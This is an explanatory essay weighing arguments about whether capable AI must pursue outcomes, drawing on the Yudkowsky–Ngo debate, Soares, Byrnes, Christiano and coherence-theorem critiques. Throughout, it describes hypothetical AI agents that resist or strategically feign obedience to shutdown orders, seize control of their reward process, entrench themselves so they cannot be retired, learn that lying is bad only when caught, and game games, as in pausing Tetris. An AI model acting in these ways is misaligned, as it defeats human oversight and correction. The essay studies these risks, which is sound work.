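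When someone then tells it to stop, stopping scores 0 and carrying on still scores 8.5, so it carries on if it can. If it also scores any forbidden release at −100, carrying on scores −100 and it stops. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from the mechanism alone whether an agent will obey. An agent may not even register the order if its search covers only edits to the code, because such a search can't represent a person who could switch it off.

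A system can also act as if it were pursuing a goal without predicting the consequences of its actions, which Arbital calls *pseudoconsequentialism*. A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may just repeat what won before, with no model of what happens if it moves the paddle. Natural selection shapes whole organisms around reproduction without predicting anything, so it doesn't adjust immediately when conditions change, as they did when humans began using birth control.

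Yudkowsky made a similar point about cats. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments happen all over its brain. Later the brain looks up the adjusted patterns, perhaps without any search at that moment, and they all point towards catching mice because past failures shaped them. So he warned against inspecting neurons one by one and concluding that the cat contains no consequentialism.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, draws the contrast for AI in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). When a language model's output forms part of a skilful plan, he says, this is almost entirely because a human would write the same thing in similar circumstances, though he thinks this could change as companies do more training that rewards success. The more brain-like AI that he expects later would produce such an output because the output belongs to an explicit plan that the AI wants to carry out.

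Two software agents could differ in the same way. One has absorbed how engineers usually deal with a missing library, and the other predicts the result of each possible fix. They might type identical commands for weeks. Told to stop, the first does whatever its training has made habitual when users say that, while the second works out what stopping would lead to. (The five readings are not a strict ladder here, because a poor planner can search and score and still never ship anything.)

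### Outcome pumps

A commenter on the debate transcript tried to clarify how the conduct and the mechanism are related by giving each its own term. An *outcome pump*, named after an imaginary device in Yudkowsky's older writing, is a system that is effective at achieving an outcome, as measured by outside observers. A *consequentialist*, in the commenter's stricter sense, is a system with something in its brain or its history that predicted the results of actions and selected the actions accordingly.

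Few would dispute that a competent consequentialist will be an outcome pump. The commenter took MIRI to be making the more substantial claim that only a consequentialist can be an outcome pump. Fires and black holes look like counterexamples, since both reach much the same end from many starting points, but nobody can redirect them towards a different end. The commenter suggested that the claim might hold only for outcome pumps that someone could aim at other targets.

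Yudkowsky didn't defend the claim in that form. He told the commenter to forget about consequentialists defined that way and talk only about powerful outcome pumps. He said, "Understand the work before understanding the engines". He acknowledged that people sometimes point to a human who did this kind of work without the dangerous tendencies. To see why, he said, you have to look at the human engine and its circumstances, and you shouldn't expect more general outcome pumps to repeat the pattern.

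A reply in the same thread suggested that physicists may have gone the other way, arriving at the concept of work by thinking about particular engines. Yudkowsky's order makes sense for seeing what all powerful systems have in common. But his own exception gives someone deciding whether to run a particular agent a reason to look at the engine as well.

### A planner for imaginary situations

In the debate, Ngo had drawn a different distinction, between searching for plans and having goals. He described a planner that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. If people gave it a hypothetical situation, it would still produce a plan that would work if that situation arose. But Ngo thought this planner differed from an agent that is trying to achieve something in the situation it is really in. In his later summary, he described the planner as "doing consequentialist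 reasoning without itself being a consequentialist".

Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent thing to build, and that it might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He gave several reasons for thinking it close to the dangerous kind:

- If someone feeds it the actual world as its hypothetical situation, it becomes the system that Ngo was contrasting it with, and nothing inside it has to change. Soares objected on behalf of other listeners that such a planner only describes plans, while the frightening kind of AI carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but said that it came down to one line of code outside the planner.
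- Training on hypothetical problems might not produce a system that cares only about hypothetical problems, just as evolution didn't produce humans who care only about reproduction.
- A plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imagined situation might do the same to its readers in the real one.

Ngo then asked whether training could get a planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system for designing molecular machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He also doubted that an AI's thoughts would divide into those two kinds.

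The first reason justifies caution, since people often connect software to other software carelessly. But it concerns how easily a person could turn the planner into an agent. Even if that takes only one line of code, the planner need not have any tendency to turn itself into one. The other two reasons matter more to the doom argument because they would apply even if the operators were careful.

When asked how to ship the program, Ngo's planner returns a list of steps. If the company changes its mind, an engineer can set the list aside, and the planner has no ongoing task to protect. Adding a loop that carries out each step and requests the next one from the planner turns it into an agent that ships software. Whether that agent obeys an order to stop depends on what the next request to the planner includes.

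### What the system wants

On the *motive reading*, a consequentialist system has lasting preferences of its own about the future of the world. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* shows how this goes beyond the rat and the lever by examining two well-known stories. In one, an AI behaves well in training only because that serves a hidden long-term goal. In the other, an AI learns to want high ratings and eventually takes control of the process that assigns them.

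According to the essay, both stories rest on a pair of assumptions. The *Planning Assumption* is that training produces systems that plan for whichever outcomes score highest by their own preferences, which is the mechanism reading with a particular kind of score. The *Preference Assumption* is that training leads systems to form preferences that stay the same across contexts and reach beyond the current training episode. An AI could be as coherent and flexible as anyone likes and still fail the second assumption. A chess program that searches deeply also fails it, since it wants nothing once the game is over. (Soares's behavioural sense of "want" is closer to the behaviour reading.)

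An observer would have to keep watching the software agent after the job ends to find a motive in it. Suppose the company moves the agent to payroll. An agent with a lasting preference for its program's success might make payroll depend on the program, so that nobody can retire the program. If this agent obeyed an order to stop, it would lose something it cares about, but it might obey anyway if it also cares about something else, such as doing what the company asks.

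The *sole-motive reading* removes that possibility. On this reading, the system has only preferences about the future, with no rule, scruple or anything else to limit how it pursues them. Byrnes separates the two readings most clearly in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (a *corrigible* AI, in his sense, lets people shut it off or change its goals). He contrasts preferences about the state of the world after a course of action is over, or preferably long after, with preferences about anything else, including what happens along the way. For example, a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another and back again is wasting money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen.

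Byrnes proposes an AI that rates each plan twice, once for how many paperclips there will eventually be and once for how well the plan fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". It then picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" matters because an AI that only wanted humans to be in control at the end could take power now and give it back later. A plan to remove the AI's own concern for human control would also score badly, so the AI would have a reason to keep that concern.

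He admits he doesn't know how to make an AI learn that idea reliably, or what the AI would do where the idea breaks down. He also admits an AI that cares only about future paperclips would make more of them. But humans have mixed preferences of this kind and still invented rocket engines, so he concludes that consequentialism is "not all-or-nothing".

It isn't clear that anyone explicitly defends the sole-motive reading. In the discussion of *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, Byrnes said there was strong evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful AI to be "pure-long-term-consequentialist", but he hadn't asked them. A reader objected that Yudkowsky never says that all of a superintelligence's preferences will be about future outcomes.

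The disagreement isn't simply between optimists and pessimists. Byrnes thinks there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI to have preferences about the distant future, and *Foom & Doom 2* predicts AI that pursues its goals ruthlessly unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough. Yet he lists consequentialist preferences among his disagreements with Yudkowsky. Joe Carlsmith, who is less pessimistic, sees real force in Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about AI with alien motives in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He is less worried than they are, mainly because he thinks people don't need to build AI whose long-term consequentialist motives they would be happy to see optimised extremely hard, especially at intermediate levels of capability.

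A software agent whose only motive is to ship its program would stop when stopping helped it ship. With the earlier scores, carrying on is worth 8.5 and stopping is worth 0, so without the −100 penalty the agent carries on. But if carrying on would get it caught and replaced before the release, carrying on is worth 0. If stopping now leaves it a 50% chance of shipping later, stopping is worth 5. The agent then stops at once and looks perfectly obedient to an observer.

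### Which reading each step needs

The five steps of the doom argument don't all need the same reading.

| Step | Reading it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Companies build AI that far outperforms people | Task: the jobs have results by which people can judge success |
| 2. The AI chooses actions for their predicted outcomes and steers past obstacles | Mechanism for the choosing, behaviour for the steering |
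| 3. Its goals are not ours | Motive |
| 4. Power serves nearly any goal | Task, as a fact about which plans work; mechanism, if that fact is to affect what the AI does |
| 5. The AI can take power from humanity | Behaviour: it has to keep going when people resist |
| Conclusion: it takes power, and humanity dies or loses control for good | Sole-motive, or a motive that outweighs everything else the AI cares about |

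Step three is debatable. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour without mentioning desires, and an agent with no lasting preferences could do great damage in a single job if its instructions were bad enough. But that agent's goal would come from whoever wrote the instructions and last only as long as the job. For an AI's goals to differ from ours in every job and survive attempts to correct them, the AI needs something like preferences of its own.

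The conclusion doesn't require the sole-motive reading either, because Thorstad's underweighting or swamping could make an AI with mixed motives about as dangerous. A defender who relies on this has to say how strong the AI's other motives are likely to be, which the formula for choosing actions doesn't specify.

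## Does solving hard problems require pursuing outcomes?

Yudkowsky gave Ngo two arguments in 2021 for expecting a capable AI to choose its actions by their outcomes. Soares added another in 2023, about long projects, and Byrnes has since developed one about how training works. These arguments support different readings of "consequentialist", and the replies are mostly about how broadly each argument applies.

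### Rules and goals

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI could follow rules, Ngo suggested that a mind could have obedience as its rough goal just as plausibly as maximising paperclips. If training rewarded obedience often enough, he expected a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct. People sometimes act against that instinct, but he thought a constraint of that strength would be a good start. Yudkowsky asked why, if following rules works as well as pursuing goals, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer.

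Yudkowsky argued that even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, because reality is complicated. Someone who wants a result and can observe the world can work out what to do in a situation that nobody foresaw. A rulebook must already contain the right instruction, such as "if you observe this, do that", and one that covered every situation would be too long to use. He thought people write regulations anyway because they don't trust officials to reason honestly about how to reach a goal. The people writing the rules do that reasoning in advance and give officials the conclusions.

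Suppose the right action depends on 30 yes-or-no facts. Those facts can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or just over a billion, and ten more facts would make it about a trillion. Writing a separate rule for each combination is infeasible. If 20 actions are available, a system that can predict their results needs only 20 predictions and a way to compare them, whatever the combination. This is a good reason to expect the mechanism reading to hold, at least roughly, wherever situations are new and varied.

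But rules don't have to be that specific. "Brake if something is in the road" covers many of the billion cases. And unlike a book of regulations, a neural network learns a function from observations to actions, so it can respond sensibly to combinations that weren't in its training data, whether or not it predicts the results of its actions. The argument works well against rules written by hand, but it is much weaker against learned skill.

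Ngo agreed with everything Yudkowsky said about complicated reality, and admitted that his original claim had been far too general. He accepted that rules couldn't replace consequentialist reasoning. But he still doubted that high-level goals about outcomes are more natural than high-level rules, and the rulebook argument doesn't show that they are. An AI could search through a vast number of ways to write a program and still have one short rule, such as "stop when told to", that overrides the result of the search. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the debate, added that people have good reason to want one another to follow rules, because rule-following agents are easier to predict and trust. He thought people were happy to accept some loss of competence in exchange.

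Yudkowsky also doubted that training would produce the obedience developers intended. He asked whether Ngo's constraint would be only as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximise genetic fitness, which is not strong at all. Even if he was right, that doesn't show that a competent AI can't follow a rule.

### One skill for many problems

Ngo also asked why training should produce a powerful general searcher when other kinds of system might score just as well. Yudkowsky said the answer depends on how hard the training process optimises. Some problems are difficult because they contain many subproblems, and an easy way to solve them all is with patterns of thought that fit together and carry over from one subproblem to the next. He expected most training processes to stumble on such patterns before they found a separate solution for each subproblem.

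Yudkowsky pointed to the human brain, which has a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", although people design cars. Our ancestors' brains evolved under pressure to do things like chip flint handaxes and outwit one another, and the same kind of brain later built nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky also cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which turned out to be more general than even he had argued for. In an earlier debate, the economist Robin Hanson had argued that AI would need training in many separate domains.

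In his analogy, a system trained to drive red cars very well will be very close to one that can drive blue cars, even if it has never encountered a blue car. In the same way, an AI that learns to solve hard scientific problems would be close to one that can plan a takeover.

This is a fairly strong argument about what an AI would be *able* to do. The analogy also shows the argument's limit, because Yudkowsky allowed that someone could at least ask for a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. Similarly, a locksmith has most of a burglar's skills but need not use them to steal. The argument supports a limited form of the mechanism reading, in which the AI has a general ability to find routes to outcomes, and that ability would work on outcomes nobody intended. It doesn't show which outcomes the AI will use that ability for, so it can't establish the motive reading.

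Ngo doubted that the ability to understand the world had to come with the ability to pursue goals. He thought a system that learns mainly by predicting the world would lack much of the machinery humans use to act on goals. It could become much better than people at understanding things while being much less *agentic*, or inclined to pursue goals through action. He thought humans were a misleading guide for two reasons. They evolved in environments where they had to spend their days moving around to survive, not solving maths problems. Their genes also pass on so little knowledge that each person has to relearn most of what their parents knew, which rewards a general ability to cope with novelty. Yudkowsky agreed with both points.

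Ngo then imagined an AI that does excellent science for a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that abilities often extend beyond their training. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL was trained on passages of around 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a factor of ten, and would have been only a little surprised by a factor of a hundred. A real limit that comes from the training data can therefore still be a poor safety measure.

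Each of them thought that ignorance was biasing the other. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what a task requires will imagine abilities to be more separable than they are. Ngo said that people who don't know how abilities work will lump them together, and Yudkowsky granted that this happens too: someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect anything that can see to hear as well. Both biases are plausible, and neither tells us how separable two particular abilities are. (The two did agree that theorem-proving might lead to dangerous abilities relatively slowly.)

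Yudkowsky objected when Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI which can solve very hard tasks "will need to be able to" search in a general way. He replied that "very very little is universally necessary over the design space." His claim was about the first general AI that current technology is likely to produce, which he expected to work in whichever ways were easiest and simplest. He counted one exception among the more plausible miracles, an AI that designs molecular machines by combining a vast number of shallow patterns and never learns generally enough to notice that its world contains people.

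So the premise that capable AI is "necessarily" consequentialist is stronger than anything Yudkowsky defended in that exchange. He could still forecast doom by claiming that current training methods very reliably produce consequentialist AI by default. But experience with those methods can undermine this claim, though it could not undermine a claim that capable AI without consequentialism is a contradiction.

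### Long projects and the off switch

Soares's post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* comes closer to claiming necessity. He was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when the pessimists would change their minds. His reply was that the AI of 2023 was also bad at large engineering projects and long book series, and that these were more or less the same fact. The argument has roughly these steps:

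1. A long-horizon task takes place in a large world that the AI can only partly observe and that keeps throwing up surprises.
2. An AI that wandered off towards a new target after each surprise would rarely finish.
3. An AI that does reliably finish must therefore keep returning to its target, whatever gets in the way.
4. To do that is to want the target, in a behavioural sense.
5. When people try to shut the AI down, they are one more thing in the way.

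Soares illustrates wanting with a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

The first four steps establish the behaviour reading largely by definition. Soares himself says the connection feels almost tautological. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree, so a fairly capable AI might be only partly goal-oriented.

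The fifth step doesn't follow from the other four alone. As with the software agent told to stop, shutdown is an obstacle only if the AI's target leaves out what people now want. Soares expects it to, because he thinks the real target will probably be a mix of things that correlated with success in training. He warns that he argues for this claim even less than for the rest. So competence at long tasks isn't enough to establish the post's most alarming conclusion, which also depends on step three of the doom argument, that the AI's goals won't be ours.

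The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the post's use of "want". He said a system can be good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. If it answers just as well when asked about Y, its skill is in connecting actions with consequences, and the user supplies the target. He argued that language models already wanted things by Soares's definition, because they could suggest ways around obstacles and could often get results if someone connected them to tools. But arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, and meeting the definition doesn't imply either. Christiano thought Soares had moved from one sense of "want" to the other.

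Christiano thought that a system that earns high reward in many different contexts is especially likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably goes with it, and that this tendency grows with competence. He wasn't claiming that capable AI would be safe, but he didn't think that long tasks had much to do with this tendency. He also asked for an example of a task that AI would not manage before it became "want-y". Another commenter relayed a test that Soares had proposed in a similar discussion, which was to train a model only on data from before 1990 and see whether it can come up with certain later ideas about what to ask of a superintelligence. That would test for original thought, but it is hard to see how passing it would reveal a lasting goal.

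The same commenter quoted a better argument from Soares, that in a chaotic world nobody can get a complete plan in advance and then shut off the planner. In chess, if an opponent has about 30 possible replies each turn, a plan that covers every sequence of ten replies needs about 590 trillion branches. The planner has to keep running as events unfold, so people need to be able to trust the planner itself.

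That defeats the idea of a single safe printout, but it doesn't show that the running planner wants anything, because a user can ask it the same question again after each surprise. Another participant described a six-month project in which a human reviews each hour of the AI's actions and rates how well they seem to serve the project. An AI trained on these ratings might come to care about pleasing the reviewer this hour, and nothing in its training would reward it for caring about month six. The project still gets done, much as a company can carry out a long strategy through employees who care only about their current assignments. Someone objected that companies work because their employees want to satisfy their bosses. That is true, but wanting to satisfy a boss is different from wanting the company to own the world. The proposal's real weakness is lost performance, because hourly ratings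 would often differ from what best serves the project. Its proponent admitted that the size of this loss was unclear.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, accepted much of this but still defended Soares. He agreed that an AI which wanted whatever its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but said it would still want things. Soares's title links ability to wanting, and does not claim that the wanting is hidden or uncontrollable. Kokotajlo preferred to settle whether capable AI has wants before arguing about whether people can see and control them. Much of his hope that people can do so rested on keeping AI systems' written reasoning faithful to what they are really doing. He agreed that more reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for successful actions, made this doubtful.

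This is a fair defence of the post, but it makes the premise much less frightening. If having wants that a user sets and can change is enough to make an AI consequentialist, the premise may well be true. The doom argument would still have to explain why a superintelligence's wants would be different.

Byrnes reached a similar verdict when he reviewed the post, even though he is a pessimist. He accepted the link and wrote that people who worry about AI are glad that language models don't work hard on long-term goals by themselves, while investors want this fixed because no such model can found and run a company. Developers are trying to give investors what they want, and as they succeed, people who worry about AI lose this reassurance.

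But he wrote that nothing in the post proves we're doomed, and listed three ways out that it doesn't discuss. The AI might have other wants strong enough to prevail in a conflict. Its want might have an internal form that doesn't make betrayal look attractive in new situations. Or humans might stay involved and never build an AI that pursues long-term goals autonomously. He saw plenty of difficulties with all three, but he complained that Soares had left out the real counterarguments, and he voted against including the post in a collection of the best from 2023.

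### Trained habits

Amodei's 2026 essay renewed this dispute. A commenter who sympathised with Amodei proposed that the disagreement might be about whether future AI will rely on consequentialist reasoning or on *shaped cognition*, meaning competence that consists of trained ways of acting, with little calculation of which action best serves an outcome.

The commenter imagined two programming agents. One searches for the actions that would maximise the probability that the software gets written, and finds that taking over the world is among them. The other has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It might understand the argument for taking over the world and still not act on it, because its training shaped it to write code, not to maximise a probability. Many people would respond the same way to an argument that they couldn't fault but that didn't move them.

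The commenter cited research on human expertise. In most established fields, novices work out what to do by reasoning about consequences, which is error-prone, while experts see the right thing to do and do it. Most people also run their lives largely by copying those around them, and this often turns out better than reasoning from first principles. But the commenter also gave the Moon landings as a counterexample, since nobody can put people on the Moon without consequentialist reasoning. The two kinds of thinking also mix, because habit determines which strategies a planner considers, and skilled habits include short stretches of planning.

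The commenter concluded that developers might be reasonably free to choose how consequentialist to make a general AI. Language models seem to run mainly on shaped cognition, so a general AI developed from them might too. The commenter would not have wanted anyone to build such an AI based on this argument alone.

An opponent in the thread thought it didn't matter how any particular AI worked, because consequentialism is extremely powerful whoever uses it, and someone else could build the more powerful system. The opponent also thought that humans sometimes failing at consequentialism wasn't very informative, since they fail at things for many reasons, and that there was more to learn from cut-throat competition, where a few people succeed or fail spectacularly.

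The opponent is right that the expertise research applies to a limited range of work. Expert habits form in fields with settled practices and a lot of feedback, whereas the doom argument is about work that nobody has done before. The Moon landing is a better comparison for such work, and it supports the mechanism reading, but the search it involved was limited. Engineers calculated the consequences of fuel loads and trajectories in great detail. More power over the government would surely have helped them get to the Moon, yet seizing it wasn't among the options they compared. They planned within the limits of professional habit, the law and ordinary decency. A hard new project can therefore require a great deal of search without requiring a search over everything, including how to deal with the people in charge.

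### Imitation and planning

The engineers were human, and a pessimist can reply that an AI may search for solutions as they did but lack their decency. Byrnes gives the most detailed argument for expecting this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). Random actions don't found companies or create new sciences, he argues, so if an AI does such things by itself, something must explain how it finds the right actions. He sees only two explanations that work in practice. One is consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. The other is imitation, in which the AI learns to predict what a skilled human would do and then does that.

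Byrnes thinks that people underestimate how odd the second process is. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict human text, and its prediction of the next word is also its output. *Foom & Doom 2* describes this as an observation turning directly into a behaviour. Human brains don't work this way, because predicting what someone else will say is a different operation from speaking. People imitate when they want to, so they become more likely to try skateboarding if someone they admire takes it up, and less likely if someone they despise does. A language model's copying doesn't depend on any such desire. Nice behaviour in human writing is usually sincere rather than a prelude to betrayal, so the model mostly copies sincere niceness.

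An agent that learns purely from reward inherits nothing of this kind. Byrnes imagines one watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. It would learn that queuing leads to ice cream after a few minutes, but it would have no reason to queue unless it already wanted ice cream. It also wouldn't care about fitting in or about Ahmed's feelings unless its reward made it care. He expects training of this kind to turn harmless-sounding objectives into ruthless ones. "It's good if the human is happy" would become a reason to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" would become "it's bad to get caught lying". This has already happened on a small scale, as when a program learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose.

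Current language models get both kinds of training. To illustrate how much of their skill comes from imitation, Byrnes gives partly invented figures for the chance that a model will correctly answer a difficult maths problem: 1 in 10⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If each bit of optimisation doubles the chance of success, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. This is a reasonable way to measure where the ability comes from, but it is less reassuring about motives. Raising the chance of some bad behaviour from 1% to 50% takes fewer than six bits, and the later training supplies about eight.

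Byrnes shares that worry. Training on human approval can't distinguish sincere niceness from niceness that lasts only until there is a chance to betray someone, so he expects it to leave the ratio between them unchanged. He thinks training on success makes the ratio worse because it favours whatever works. He describes this as an exchange rate, with developers giving up some niceness to gain competence. More careful training could reduce the loss of niceness, but he doesn't know whether it could eliminate it.

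He thinks language models won't reach superintelligence if they keep relying on imitation. He expects that they would never get far beyond what humans have written, and that some other kind of AI would overtake them. If someone does find a way to make language models superintelligent, he expects it to work by adding consequentialism. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagines millions of AIs in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. He argues that to build new sciences, as humans did, they would need a standard of success for deciding which new ideas to keep, or their errors would pile up. That standard would act as an objective, and the more the AIs learned from it, the more diluted their original human niceness would become.

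Several readers thought Byrnes had ruled out too much. One suggested that developers could keep training an AI's character throughout, so that its share of the training never shrank to nothing. The same reader noted that people interpret new experiences through values they already have, which often strengthens those values, and that they learn a lot from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of an outcome. When someone asked how Byrnes knew there were only two explanations, another commenter answered that these are the only two methods anyone has made work in decades of trying. That is decent evidence, but it doesn't exclude a third method or a safe mixture of the two.

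Another reader asked why a model couldn't imitate the human process of invention. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), but can't imitate the learning in between well enough to apply it to a subject that doesn't exist yet. This is a prediction about what language models can do, and the case for ruthlessness depends heavily on it. Human inventors are also consequentialists by Byrnes's definition, but most of them aren't ruthless, so seeking outcomes doesn't always make an agent ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and credits the social instincts that evolution gave humans. In his own research, he is trying to find a reward function that would do the same for an AI.

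His argument therefore supports the motive reading, and something close to the sole-motive reading, for AI that gets its competence from reinforcement learning or planning, if its developers haven't solved the problem he is working on. It doesn't show that competence itself requires ruthlessness, since he cites humans as competent without being ruthless.

In June 2026, Byrnes wrote in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* that he was at least vaguely sympathetic to people who think that more powerful language models "might or might not" become badly misaligned. To show that they definitely will, a pessimist would have to rule out every remedy that uses known techniques, such as fixing training environments that reward cheating, limiting the amount of reinforcement learning, or paying teams of experts to spend hours judging each output. Byrnes is still very pessimistic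 about superintelligence because he expects it to come from a different kind of AI, which nobody has invented yet.

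## Can theorems or competition make the premise necessary?

If superintelligence comes from a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet, as Byrnes expects, nobody can look at its training to see how it will choose. Confidence about it would have to come from an argument that covers any capable system, however it is designed. Pessimists have taken one such argument from decision theory, which shows that certain ways of choosing leave an agent open to exploitation. Another is that AI that pursues outcomes will outcompete any other kind people build.

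### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any item for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money.

This is a *money pump*. According to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, such arguments try to show that an agent that breaks some rule of rationality would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices were coming. The agent's preferences are enough to cause this loss, without any mistake about the facts.

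Circular preferences break one of the four conditions in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The conditions are about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
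- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of them.

According to the theorem, an agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can give each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value. These numbers are the agent's utilities, and their expected value is the same sum of P(o | a) × U(o) as in Arbital's definition of consequentialist cognition.

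The resemblance is misleading because the theorem is about how to describe an agent's choices, not what produces them. A full list of preferences between ten outcomes has 45 entries, one for each pair, but if the preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, and the theorem gives the conditions under which ten numbers, one per outcome, can still summarise every choice between lotteries. The agent may never calculate anything, so the theorem can't establish the mechanism reading. It also doesn't limit which outcomes get the high numbers.

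Pessimists have nevertheless built an argument, known as a *coherence argument*, on results like this one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley set it out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) to attack it. A strategy is *dominated* if some alternative is better in a way the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument is that any agent we can't describe as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies, and that sufficiently advanced AI won't follow them, so it will act as an expected utility maximiser. Writers usually go on to predict that such AI will have goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

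### A utility function for a twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the final step, from maximising expected utility to having goals. A robot that does nothing but twitch can be a perfect maximiser of expected utility without trying to achieve anything. Its utility function could give 1 point for each step in which the robot does what it would in fact do, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for each step in which it does anything else. Over 100 steps the robot would score 100, the maximum.

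(The function needs a small repair if twitching can end the game. If the robot is about to twitch itself off a table at step 3, a single different move would cost one point and earn 97 more. Giving it 0 for ever after its first departure solves this.)

The trick works because the robot's utilities are about whole histories, and nothing in the theorem forbids that. (Byrnes's restaurant customer, who enjoys making the waiter run, escapes the charge of wasting money in the same way.)

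Preferences about histories can also include rules. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*, a LessWrong post, describes a trading agent that copies another trader who cares only about profit. The agent gets 1 point for matching the other trader's next move if that move is legal, or for making no trade if it is illegal. The agent maximises expected utility just as strictly as the trader it copies, and it never breaks the law. Similarly, a software agent that stops whenever someone at the company tells it to could satisfy all four conditions.

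The post's other example is a chess program, which can be far better than any human while considering only legal moves. However, a system's effects can reach beyond the actions it considers. In the discussion of Shah's argument, a commenter gave a hypothetical case in which a chess program might learn to shut down other programs with no information about them. A very wide search through possible moves can use up a computer's memory, and some operating systems respond by closing other programs. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training reinforces the wide searches.

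Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI, but he denies that the theorem is a reason to expect it. He suggests imagining an AI in a universe it can predict perfectly. The AI never faces a lottery, so almost all that remains of the theorem is transitivity, which means that if the AI prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. That doesn't imply the AI would end humanity, so anyone who thinks it would still be dangerous must have some other reason.

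Stronger assumptions make it possible to prove something with more content. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) uses a model in which each action leads to one definite next state, and considers only values over the state at some final time. An agent in this model can't value twitching for its own sake, but that is because the model assumes an agent that cares how things end up, and whether capable AI must care about that is the point in dispute.

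### The egg and the album

Thornley objects to an earlier step. He went through the theorems that AI safety writers cite and found none showing that agents who fail to maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated policies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

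An agent that always has to choose something can still have incomplete preferences. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between them. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as an extra dollar settles a choice between two pots of ten dollars. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. No set of utilities can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, and the egg with a dollar must have a higher utility than the egg alone.

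A money pump exists for these agents too. An agent with the egg and a dollar can keep them or trade them for a choice between the album and the egg alone. It has no preference between what it has and the album, so it might make the trade. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it might then take the egg and lose a dollar for nothing.

Thornley's agent avoids this by following a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It has turned down the egg with the dollar, so it won't take the egg alone. It takes the album instead, and has no reason to regret that.

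The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Such an agent goes on to a second choice only if at least one of the later options is no worse than what it is giving up. The rule therefore always leaves it an option, and transitivity ensures that this option isn't worse than what the rule forbids. Gustafsson has money pumps for the other three conditions, but they assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with gaps in its preferences. The philosopher Adam Bales has also rejected the inference that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation.

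In reply to Thornley's post, Yudkowsky said he would swap the two incomparable items in whichever direction helped him complete a cycle, since the agent wouldn't object. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule he proposed would object in time to prevent this. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of something that steers the future powerfully, doesn't fit the theory and still isn't dominated. Without one, he said, Thornley might as well point to a rock and say the theorem doesn't apply to it.

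Another commenter offered as a candidate an agent that follows Thornley's rule and prefers one basket of fruit to another only if the first has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas. The commenter asked how a maximiser of equal intelligence would "eat" this agent. That seems to be the right question, because if an agent loses nothing by having gaps in its preferences, the money-pump argument gives it no reason to close them.

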